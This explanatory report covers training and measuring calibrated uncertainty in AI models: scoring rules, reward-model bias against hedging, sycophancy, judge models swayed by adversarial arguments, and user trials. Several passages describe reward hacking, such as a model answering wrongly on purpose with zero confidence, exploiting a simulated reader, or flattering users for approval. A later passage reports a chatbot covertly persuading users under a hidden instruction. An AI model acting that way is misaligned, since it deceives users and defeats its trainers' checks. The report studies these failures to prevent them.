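An answer on whether euthanasia should be legal should separate the facts from the values. The assistant can say how strong the evidence is that safeguards work, and then give the best case for a dying person's choice and for the protection of life, each in terms its supporters would accept. It should also say that no study could settle how much weight each deserves. To help a user who wants to reach a view, it could ask whether they would still object to legalisation if the safeguards worked perfectly. Someone who answers yes will learn that their objection does not depend on how well the safeguards work.

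An answer about why one company bought another should distinguish confirmed facts, reported motives and the assistant's own guesses, and name the source of each report. It can also explain how strong the evidence from each source is. A press release that promises better products is weak evidence, because a company would probably say that whatever its motive. A genuine email in which an executive admits that the aim was to remove a competitor would be much stronger, because the admission could harm the company. An investor or employee who has to decide before such documents appear could ask which possible motives would change their plans, and look for evidence about those first.

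## How could an assistant be trained to do this?

Developers can train a model to report its confidence honestly by scoring that confidence along with its answers, which works well for questions with a known answer. Many contested questions have no known answer, so developers would need to score something else. Scoring the wrong thing could teach the model to hedge on everything or to agree with whoever is asking.

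### Why guessing pays

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that this stage makes some false statements almost inevitable, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will probably get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

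Further training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but the usual tests discourage it. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with chance p of being right earns p points on average, while declining to answer earns 0, so guessing scores higher on average however small p is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but its scoring guide might still rate an admission of ignorance below a passable answer containing false statements.

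Suppose two models can each correctly answer 70 of 100 questions without guessing. One responds "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets 6 of the 30 right and scores 76. A developer who picks the model with the higher score will pick the second, even though it made 24 false statements.

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for mistakes. The test would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. An answer with chance p of being right then earns, on average,

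p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by (1 − t) shows that this is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering raises the expected score only above the threshold. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, 75% means 3 points, and 90% means 9. (The paper prints 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) With a 75% threshold, the cautious model in the example still scores 70, while the guesser scores 76 − 24 × 3 = 4.

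The instructions have to state the threshold, because otherwise the model has no target for how cautious to be. A stated threshold also makes honesty easier to check. If a tester raises it from 50% to 90%, a model whose confidence matches its accuracy should decline more questions and make fewer mistakes.

This scheme works better for questions about birthdays than for questions about the minimum wage, where "I don't know" would be nearly as unhelpful as a guess. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that an answer can be something other than right, wrong or "I don't know". For a contested question, the model has to learn how confident to sound.

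### How ratings discourage hedging

Human preferences push models in the same direction as the tests. Developers commonly show people two answers, ask which is better, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. They then adjust the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined one public reward model and the human choices used to train it. The model was given questions about capital cities with only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". It scored plain openings 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the human choices, raters picked hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and slightly preferred plain texts to emphatic ones, so they seem to have disliked doubt without favoring emphasis.

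Some of the hedged texts may have lost because they were worse in other ways. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) avoided this problem by attaching different confidence scores to identical responses. Reward models consistently favoured the version with the higher confidence score, whether or not people had liked the response.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) still found the bias in all five reward models it tested, including one at the top of a public ranking. All five scored wrong answers higher without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of them, which reverses the order OpenAI wants. Adding this hedge to the right answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

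Fein and colleagues found a fairly simple way to reduce reward models' penalty for hedging. They recorded a model's internal activity for hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's activity that represents hedging, and they removed the activity along it before the model calculated its score. The penalty shrank in all five models. The models now scored unhedged answers higher on questions where they could already pick the right answer, and hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong. The method did not work well on the models' tendency to reward agreement with the user, which seems to have no single direction to remove.

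### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward itself. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When developers train models to reason this way, they usually give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so guessing pays here too. Damani and colleagues had the model state its confidence as a number and subtracted a penalty when that number was off:

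reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The penalty, (q − c)², is the Brier score, a common proper scoring rule. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has chance p of being right, the average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The model's average reward is highest when q = p, because any other value makes the last term larger. At q = p the average reward is p², so the model also gains by finding answers that are more likely to be right. Suppose its best answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns only 0.20. If more careful reasoning raises the chance to 80%, stating 80% earns 0.64 on average.

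The reward also discourages blanket hedging. A model that states 50% confidence in an answer with a 90% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.65, compared with 0.81 if it had stated 90%. But stating 50% when the true chance is 60% lowers the average reward by only 0.01, so training puts little pressure on a model to make fine distinctions.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any loss by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports similar behavior in a model trained to forecast events, which answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples when rewarded with a Brier score alone. Adding a reward for accuracy gave the best results on both accuracy and calibration.

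Not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score. The logarithmic score penalises a right answer given with confidence q by −log q and a wrong one by −log(1 − q). For any given answer, a model still scores best on average by stating its true confidence. But if the answer has probability p of being right, an honest model's average score, including 1 point for a right answer, is p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p). With natural logarithms, this is negative for any p between 0 and about 65%, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0. The model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose than to give an honest best guess with a 50% chance of being right. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty never exceeds the 1 point that a right answer earns.

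Damani and colleagues tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small, old open model. They trained it on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. The table compares the trained model with the untrained one and with one rewarded only for right answers. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence.

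| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error, same kind | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding honest confidence barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions. In mathematics, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 72.7%. The model's confidence also became more informative. Given one right and one wrong answer to familiar questions, it was more confident in the right one 69% of the time, whereas the model trained on right answers alone did no better than chance.

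On unfamiliar datasets, however, the model's confidence still differed from its accuracy by 21 percentage points on average, and it sometimes expressed high confidence in answers that contradicted each other. Contested questions would be even less familiar. But just telling the model trained on right answers to think about its uncertainty achieved much less, reducing its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34.

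### From numbers to words

A model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated without its users knowing how confident it is. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right, but writes "The answer is X" every time. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but a user who sees only the words will trust every answer too much.

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) score a model's wording by its effect on a reader. They call a text calibrated if it leads its reader to make calibrated forecasts. Suppose a model writes paragraphs about takeovers, and readers then estimate the chance that each of several companies was the buyer. The paragraphs are calibrated if, for example, the companies given a 70% chance turn out to be the buyer about 70% of the time, whatever phrases the model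 used.

Training had two stages. In the first, the model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and another model summarised them in one paragraph that reported how often each claim had appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named the same band in answer to a music question, the summary might name that band with 90% confidence. The first model then learned to write such summaries directly. In the second stage, a simulated reader read each new paragraph and assigned probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability that this reader assigned to the right answer.

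The logarithmic score does no harm here, because the model scores well only if it makes the right answer seem likely to the reader. A reader who learns only that one answer is wrong still gives the right one a low probability, so the model scores poorly. The logarithmic score would do harm in the scheme of Damani and colleagues, where a model could protect its score by being certain that its own answer was wrong.

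Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, an early open model, on trivia questions. Human and simulated readers of its texts made better-calibrated forecasts than readers of texts from versions trained only to be accurate, with similar or better accuracy. The improvement carried over to science questions and to short biographies, although the model had not been trained to write biographies. Its readers' forecasts were about as well calibrated as those of GPT-4's readers, even though GPT-4 was a far more knowledgeable model.

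The human readers were told to ignore what they already knew. That makes sense for trivia, but few people could do it when reading about vaccines or euthanasia. The trained model also wrote sentences such as "I estimate with 75% confidence", often several in one paragraph, which few people would want to read in every answer.

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) improved hedging without any training. They used another model to write instructions that describe an assistant with a keen sense of how sure it is, along with examples of hedges. To measure faithful hedging, they compared how decisive each statement sounded with how consistently the model repeated it when asked again. A perfect match scores 1, and a random tone would score about 0.5. On one set of trivia questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.57 with a simple instruction to express uncertainty and 0.75 with the new instructions.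 With only the examples of hedges, it scored about 0.69. Across 14 models, faithfulness rose by up to 61%, with little change in accuracy.

Human judges preferred the new answers to those from the simple instruction 83% of the time, so people don't always rate answers lower for expressing uncertainty. Both sets came from models told to express uncertainty, which may have made the better-placed hedges easier to notice.

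Faithful hedging can conflict with calibration. Two established methods for aligning confidence with accuracy cut GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness score from 0.57, one to 0.13 and the other to 0.21. A developer therefore has to measure both faithfulness and calibration.

To reward good hedging during training, a developer needs a quick way to tell how confident a sentence sounds. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), Tao, Yeh and colleagues had people rate the confidence of 10,000 sentences from 0 to 100, then trained a small program to predict the ratings. The program cost almost nothing to run, and its typical error was about 7 points, compared with nearly 14 for GPT-5. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the sentences improved its hedging. But the researchers discarded ratings far from the average and tested the program only on sentences that still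 had at least three ratings. The small error therefore shows how well the program predicts an average reader's rating, and individual readers disagree a great deal about words such as "possible".

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) rewrites a model's answer so that the hedges match the model's confidence. It treats each hedge as a range of confidence levels instead of a single number, and it outperformed prompt-based methods. It still depends on a good estimate of the model's confidence, and the best estimate requires asking the model the same question repeatedly, which takes a lot of compute. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) pursues MetaFaith's goal through training.

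### What could replace an answer key?

Most of these methods train the model on questions with known answers. But the proof behind Damani and colleagues' reward holds for any yes-or-no signal, including whether the user approved of an answer. With that signal, the model would learn to choose the answer most likely to win approval. It would tell someone who opposes a higher minimum wage that it destroys jobs, and tell a supporter the opposite. Its stated confidence would accurately reflect how likely each user was to approve of the answer, rather than how likely the answer was to be true.

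Random errors in the training signal teach a model to hedge on everything. Suppose an answer key is wrong about 20% of yes-or-no claims, and the model can't tell which ones. A model that is 99% sure of a claim then scores best on average by stating 79% (0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.2). It would learn to say "probably" about settled facts because the key was unreliable.

Four substitutes seem worth considering for contested questions.

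| Substitute | What the model gets points for | Where it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Questions resolved later | Forecasts that turn out well | Takeovers, elections and other events |
| Expert surveys | Predicting how specialists answer | The minimum wage |
| Graded reviews of evidence | Matching a panel's rating of the evidence | Vaccines and other health questions |
| Written principles | Following rules, as judged by another model | Any question, including euthanasia |

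Models can be trained on questions about the future, whose answers eventually become known, and this training need not make them timid. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a forecasting system trained with a rubric that scored each stage of its work. After training, the system gave more than 90% confidence to 21% of its forecasts, about as many as before, and all 26 of these were right. GPT-5.5 was right in 79% of the forecasts to which it gave more than 80% confidence. Twenty-six forecasts are too few to show that the system would almost never be wrong when it is this confident.

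But contested questions are often about causes or motives, which time may not reveal. Next year's employment figures will show how many people have jobs after a rise in the minimum wage, but not how many would have had jobs without it. A developer can check in June whether a merger has closed as forecast, but the motive behind it may stay hidden. Lawsuits reveal some motives, but those cases may be unusual, and a model that learned only from them might suspect wrongdoing too often. The developer would have to hope that a model trained to express the right confidence about events would also do so about causes and motives, and the results on unfamiliar datasets suggest that the training would carry over only partly.

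Expert surveys work better for the minimum wage. The model could estimate the chance that a randomly chosen economist would agree with a claim, and a Brier score would reward an honest estimate. In the poll mentioned earlier, 38% agreed with the claim about the US minimum wage. A model that said 80% would receive an average penalty (0.80 − 0.38)², or about 0.18 points, higher than one that said 38%. The model would learn to report how much economists agree or disagree. It would also learn any mistake that most specialists share, and would keep reporting an old poll's result after opinion had changed. Somebody also has to decide who counts as a specialist, which is hard when the subject is a company's secret motives.

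Another way to use people's answers is to reward those that are more common than people expect. In this method, called Bayesian Truth Serum, respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. If 30% give an answer that respondents expected from only 10%, that answer earns a bonus. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) adapts the method to train models not to flatter, because telling users what they want to hear earns little if everyone expects it. The mathematical guarantee assumes that respondents form their views independently, given the overall mix of opinion. If the respondents were copies of one model, they could all make the same mistake without expecting it to be common, and the mistake would then earn the bonus.

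For health questions, a developer could reward a model for matching the ratings of a panel that has reviewed the evidence. But these ratings usually describe how good the evidence is, not how likely a claim is to be true. If the reward confused the two, the model would learn to sound doubtful about every health measure that nobody has tested in a large trial, including sensible ones. The reward would have to score the likelihood and the strength of the evidence separately. Reviews also take years and cover few topics, so a model trained on them might treat the absence of a review as a reason for doubt.

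A value question such as euthanasia has no correct answer for a panel to find, but a model can still describe accurately what people think and why. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (2026) trains models on the spread of human answers instead of a single right one. The model lists several beliefs that people might hold, then answers as someone who holds each one. The method matches each human answer to the belief that best explains it and scores the model's predictions separately for each belief. Two groups might support legal euthanasia for different reasons, and a single figure for support would hide that. The method would work badly for the vaccine question, because an accurate picture of public opinion would make a settled matter look open.

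People's answers to value questions may also be partly noise. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often make up an opinion on the spot, especially about values. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

Written principles can cover every kind of question. A developer writes down what a good answer should do, for instance that it should say which side the evidence favours, and another model marks each answer. But the assistant learns whatever the marking rewards. Suppose the judge gives 1 point for a correct main claim and 1 for acknowledging uncertainty. A hedged answer about vaccines then scores 2 and a plain one scores 1, so the assistant learns to hedge everything. Without the second point, an existing preference for confident answers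 might prevail. Fein and colleagues found that reward models also respond to the order of answers and to writing style, neither of which affects whether an answer is true.

Choosing the training questions carefully could prevent some of this. Half of them could be about settled facts, and the model would lose points for needless hedges, so it could no longer score well by hedging everything. To discourage flattery, simulated users with opposite opinions could ask the same question, and the model would earn points only if it reached the same conclusion for both. It could still reach the same wrong conclusion twice, so these measures would need to be combined with one of the other substitutes.

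Trainers can also check a model's reasoning without knowing the right answer. If a model is 70% sure of a claim, new evidence could move its confidence in either direction, but on average it should stay at 70%. If the model's starting opinion predicts which way it will move, it is probably looking for support for what it already believes. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this principle to test models on forecasting questions and on value questions from a web forum where people invite others to change their minds. The test can reveal this one kind of bias, but a model whose confidence always stayed at 50% would get a perfect score, so using the test as the only reward would encourage blanket hedging.

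### Rewarding what readers believe later

None of these rewards would fall if an assistant gave good answers about the minimum wage but left its users suspicious of everything else. An untested alternative is to reward the assistant for how well its users judge later claims on unrelated topics.

A reader would discuss a contested question with the assistant and, some time later, judge 10 true and 10 false claims about other subjects without its help. The assistant's reward would depend on how well the reader told the true claims from the false ones. The developer would need an answer key only for these later claims, which could be about ordinary facts. Band and colleagues also rewarded text by its effect on readers, but they asked questions about the same topic as the text.

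Discernment alone isn't enough, because the blanket doubter in the example at the start of the report had the same discernment as the starting reader. The reward therefore needs a penalty for believing too many or too few claims overall. One version would be

reward = (H − F) − |B − 0.5|

where H is the share of true claims believed, F is the share of false claims believed, and B is the share of all 20 claims believed, which should be one half. The starting reader, who believed 7 true and 4 false claims, would earn the assistant 0.25. The blanket doubter, who believed 5 and 2, would earn it 0.15, and the reader with better judgement, who believed 7 and 2, would earn it 0.45. The score of a similar reader who had talked about something harmless would serve as the baseline.

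Some evidence suggests that the way an assistant words one answer changes how people treat the next. *Relying on the Unreliable* reports an experiment in which people decided 50 times whether to rely on an AI's answer to a trivia question and learned each time whether they had chosen well. When the AI's hedges matched its accuracy from the start, people learned to use them almost perfectly within about 20 questions. In another version, the AI sounded sure of five wrong answers early on. Even after its wording had become accurate again, people made the right choice 86% of the time, compared with 98% for a group that had seen five needless hedges on right answers. Each group had only 25 people before the researchers removed the worst performers. Participants also judged the same AI on the same kind of question throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that the effect spreads to unrelated claims.

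The main practical obstacle is that one conversation probably changes a reader very little. With only 20 claims, chance alone would typically shift a reader's measured discernment by about 0.2, enough to hide a real effect of 0.02. Reinforcement learning needs many scores, so a developer would have to train a simulated reader on results from real people. Band and colleagues could train their simulated reader on another model's forecasts, because it mostly had to find answers and probabilities in a paragraph. Predicting how a conversation about euthanasia will affect someone's trust in a news story next week is much harder, and the assistant might learn to exploit the simulated reader's mistakes.

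The assistant could also earn the reward in unwelcome ways. It might end every answer with a lecture on how to spot false news, or try to make readers generally more trusting if that raised their scores. It could mislead people about the minimum wage and still score well, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer to the original question was right. The developer would have to combine this reward with one for accuracy, and would need users' consent to train on changes in their beliefs.

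## How could one measure whether an assistant makes its users cynical?

Researchers would have to test both the assistant's answers and their effect on users. Testing the answers can show whether the assistant hedges settled claims as much as open ones, and it is inexpensive enough to do before every release. Only a trial with real people can show whether users start to doubt claims they never discussed with the assistant.

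### Paired questions

One way to test the answers is to write pairs of similarly worded questions, one about a settled claim and the other about an open one. For example, "Are humans warming the climate?" could be paired with "Are humans making hurricanes more frequent?" The two questions should share a subject. If all the settled questions were about physics and all the open ones about medicine, a model that hedged every medical answer would appear to follow the evidence.

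The settled claims should include both true and false ones and should not all favor the same political side. Specialists would have to decide which claims are settled and review the list as evidence changes. Questions about values, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, need a separate test, because adding hedges to a moral opinion does not make it a good answer.

The table shows invented results for four assistants.

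| Assistant | Settled answers hedged | Open answers hedged | All answers hedged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges almost everything | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Hedges almost nothing | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0 points |
| Hedges at random | 45% | 45% | 45% | 0 points |
| Follows the evidence | 10% | 80% | 45% | 70 points |

The assistant that hedges at random and the one that follows the evidence hedge equally often overall. They differ only in how much more often they hedge on open questions than on settled ones. Similarly, measuring discernment distinguishes readers whose judgement has improved from those who doubt everything.

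A tester should still report both rates. An assistant that hedged 30% of its settled answers and all of its open ones would also have a difference of 70 points, but would hedge three times as many settled answers as the best assistant in the table. With 200 pairs, chance would typically move that assistant's measured difference by up to 7 points either way. The tester should also ask each question in several wordings, since Amayuelas and colleagues found that the wording of a request affects political answers more than the choice of model does.

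### Why counting hedge words can mislead

The simplest way to check whether each answer contains a hedge is to have a program search for words on a list. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used such a program to look for subjects on which GPT-4o-mini, an old model, sounded too sure.

Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, acted as the auditor. It proposed a subject, such as the health effects of seed oils or the causes of the Bronze Age collapse, and wrote 20 questions about it. The program then counted the answers that contained no hedge words. Madras and colleagues expected a well-calibrated model to hedge at least 67% of its answers on contested topics, so the auditor tested whether more than 33% were unhedged. If the true rate were exactly 33%, 11 or more of the 20 answers would be unhedged only 3.5% of the time.

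An auditor that tries many subjects will still find some that fail by chance. The method therefore combines evidence from repeated rounds of questions and demands stronger evidence the more subjects the auditor has tried. It aims for no more than 10% of the reported patterns to be false on average. In the hedging test, it reported about 12 patterns per run, and nearly all appeared again in 100 new questions. Just asking GPT-4o-mini to describe its own habits produced 7.5 patterns per run, of which fewer than one held up. So developers should not rely on a model's own account of when it hedges.

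This audit usefully finds missing hedges on contested topics, but it cannot detect needless hedges on settled ones. If a developer trained a model to pass, the easiest way would be to have it put "may" in every answer. A matching audit of settled topics, with a low limit on the share of hedged answers, would detect this. The researchers also chose the 33% limit by judgement, not by measuring good answers.

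Counting words can also misclassify individual answers. Consider two answers about the minimum wage:

> A higher minimum wage destroys jobs, though perhaps not in every town.

> Economists disagree. Some studies find job losses and others find none.

A program that looks for "perhaps" would count an overconfident answer containing that word as hedged and a more accurate answer without it as unhedged. If its list also included "can" or "extremely small", it would count "No study can rule out an extremely small effect" as a hedge, even in an answer that began by clearly denying that vaccines cause autism.

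Longer answers are more likely to contain a hedge word. If each sentence has a 10% chance of containing one, an answer of three sentences has a 27% chance of counting as hedged and an answer of 20 sentences has an 88% chance. A model could therefore improve its score on contested topics just by writing more.

### Can another model judge the hedging?

A language model can read the whole answer and judge how much it hedges. *Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, used a scale from an existing test of political answers:

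1. a clear, direct argument with no opposing views, uncertainty or caveats
2. one minor caveat
3. several caveats, but a clear main position
4. so many caveats or competing views that the argument is much weaker
5. so much hedging that the position is hard to find

The scale counts opposing arguments as hedging. This helps on the vaccine question, where an answer with false balance would score high. But an answer that fairly describes both sides of the minimum-wage debate would also score high, and so might one that mentions a myth to refute it. Only the paired questions can show whether the hedging was justified.

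The Meta researchers tested how stable the judgments of nine models were, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model judged about 100 answers to political questions, giving either a yes-or-no verdict on hedging or a score from 1 to 5. When the researchers repeated an identical request ten times, yes-or-no verdicts changed 0.1% of the time. Scores almost never moved by two points or more, the smallest change the researchers counted.

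The judges were much less stable when someone disputed their verdicts for up to ten turns. The table shows how often they changed them.

| Challenge | Yes-or-no verdict changed | Score changed by two points or more |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 12% | 13% |
| A counterargument | 30% | 11% |
| An invented expert who disagrees | 39% | 16% |
| Three invented reviewers who disagree | 54% | 32% |
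| A mixture of these | 48% | 31% |
| Arguments that another model adapts to the judge's replies | 64% | 72% |

For the adaptive arguments, the researchers counted a verdict as changed if any of three models persuaded the judge to change it. Stability also depended heavily on which model was the judge. Across all the challenges, GPT-5.2 kept 89% of its yes-or-no verdicts on hedging, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet kept 13%.

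In an ordinary test nobody argues with the judge, so it matters most that the judge gives the same verdict when asked again. But in training, an assistant that earns points from a judge might learn to influence the verdict, for instance by describing its own answers as balanced. A stable judge can also make the same mistake every time. *Jagged Judges* had no correct answers for hedging, so it could not show how often the verdicts were right.

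A tester should therefore compare a sample of the verdicts with ratings from people. Using several judges also helps. Across all the tasks in the study, including judging toxicity and spotting AI-written text, disagreement among the nine models predicted which verdicts would change under pressure better than one model's inconsistency did. The answers that judges disagree on are the most worth having a person rate.

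### A trial with users

Even a perfect score on the paired questions would not show how the answers affect people. Kim, Steyvers, Rathi, Warren and their colleagues studied how people respond to an assistant's expressions of confidence, but they measured reliance on its answers or trust in the assistant, so their experiments don't show whether hedging makes people more cynical in general.

Researchers could randomly assign people to use one of three assistants for two months. One would hedge according to the evidence, one would add a caution to every answer, and one would hedge as little as it could without saying anything false. All three would use the same model, which would generate an answer first and then reword it, so that the versions differed only in how they conveyed doubt. Researchers could use the paired questions to confirm this before the trial. They would also need to check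 that the versions were equally accurate and that their answers were similar in length, since people tend to trust longer answers more.

Participants would complete the same survey at the start, at the end and at least a month later. The last survey matters because the effects that Hoes and colleagues found had disappeared after a week. The survey should measure blanket doubt, cynicism and learned helplessness separately, because each can occur without the others.

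| Outcome | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Discernment | Share of true claims believed minus share of false ones | Falls |
| Response bias | Share of all claims believed, when half are true | Falls well below one half |
| Cynicism | Agreement that journalists, scientists or officials deceive people on purpose | Rises |
| Willingness to look further | How often people open a source before answering or giving up | Falls |
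| Trust in sources | Separate ratings of reliable and unreliable sources | Falls for both |

If people believed fewer claims but did not think worse of anyone's motives, they would have become more doubtful without becoming cynical. If they stopped opening sources while their cynicism scores stayed the same, that would look more like epistemic learned helplessness. It would be an improvement if they lost trust only in unreliable sources.

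The survey must use claims that participants never discussed with the assistant, because otherwise it would partly measure what the assistant had taught them. Taking the claims from news that appeared after the last conversation would be safer than removing the claims that came up in each person's conversations. The three assistants might lead people to discuss different things, so removing claims could leave the groups with different tests.

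Researchers should tell participants beforehand that the assistants may convey doubt in different ways, and explain afterwards which version each person used. They should also stop the trial early if one version is clearly doing harm.

### How many people would it take?

Any effect on general beliefs will probably be small, so the trial needs many participants. Suppose researchers want to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups. If they measure discernment with 20 claims, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 0.2, so they would need to detect a difference of roughly two percentage points.

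The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. With d = 0.1, n is about 1,570. Three groups would need 4,710 people, and if 19% of participants dropped out, the researchers would have to start with about 5,800. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many people.

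Testing five outcomes instead of one makes a false positive more likely. The researchers could choose one main outcome in advance, or require stronger evidence for each of the five, which would raise the sample size needed to about 2,340 per group.

The survey at the start can reduce the number of participants needed, because it lets researchers adjust for existing differences between people. If participants' first and last scores have a correlation of 0.7, about half as many participants are enough. This would help less with discernment, because a score based on 20 claims varies a lot by chance.

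A trial that measured no difference between groups would still be informative. With 1,570 people in each group, researchers could be fairly confident that the true effect was no larger than 0.07 standard deviations in either direction.

### A trial that lasted eight weeks

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a trial of about this length, with a little over half as many people. It studied political persuasion and did not measure cynicism, but it shows that such a trial is possible and where it can go wrong.

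The researchers built their own chatbot, with web search, voice and other common features, and emailed invitations to almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 people enrolled and spent four weeks getting used to it. In August 2026 the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

One group (1,422 people) used a chatbot that had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It was supposed to do this briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these groups (632 people) also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while the other (1,106 people) talked about autumn.

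Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The hidden arguments had little effect partly because many people never saw one. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to every version of the chatbot, and the share rose to 60% by the end. But even among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

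A trial of hedging should have less trouble reaching people. Participants in the hidden-persuasion group had about 65 conversations each, and an assistant that added a caution to every answer would reach them in all of those. But many of the conversations might be about recipes or travel, where a caution may have little effect on whether people believe the news. Researchers could therefore ask participants to check a few factual claims each week, as Velez and colleagues did during the first four weeks.

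The hidden persuasion also led people to rate the chatbot as more biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and as trying harder to persuade them (0.13), and it made them less willing to keep using it (0.11). Their answers to a direct question about trust in the chatbot did not clearly change, so a trial of hedging that asked only about trust could miss similar effects.

In the study by Velez and colleagues, 81% of participants in every group completed the final survey. High retention matters because an annoying assistant could drive away its most sceptical users and then look harmless among those who remained. The researchers paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations and $10 for the final survey. At those rates, a hedging trial with 5,800 people would cost up to about $240,000, not counting the other surveys.

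The researchers had also asked participants about basic income several times before the trial. Adjusting for those answers cut the statistical uncertainty roughly in half, about as much as quadrupling the number of participants would have. Researchers studying cynicism should therefore measure it more than once before they assign anyone to an assistant.

The sample was less representative. Fewer than one in a thousand invited people enrolled, and participants were more politically engaged than other voters. Cynics may be especially likely to ignore an email from a university, so a trial that recruits this way might provide little evidence about people who are already cynical.

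An earlier experiment on the same platform suggests that effects on general beliefs can last for weeks. Over nine days in July, researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some users a positive view of it and others a balanced one. The positive version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations at first and 0.10 three weeks later, but the shift was close to zero after nine weeks. Eight weeks after the first survey, however, users of the positive version were still about 0.1 standard deviations less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. An assistant can therefore change what people think experts believe, and a trial with 1,570 people per group could detect an effect of that size.

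The main trial did not measure how long its effects lasted. The researchers had planned a follow-up survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the initial effect was so small. A trial about cynicism should keep the follow-up survey whatever the initial results are, since a habit of doubt could grow or fade after people stop using the assistant.

### Do people keep looking for answers?

Willingness to look further is hard to measure with a questionnaire, because people may say they check sources when they don't. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured persistence, a related trait, by observing when people gave up.

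In the first experiment, some participants solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while others worked without help. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People could press a "skip" button at any time, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping showed that they had chosen not to try. A second experiment repeated the test with fractions, and a third used reading comprehension. The table shows the results for the last three problems.

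| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever using AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used the AI solved fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more, although the difference in the second experiment was not statistically significant.

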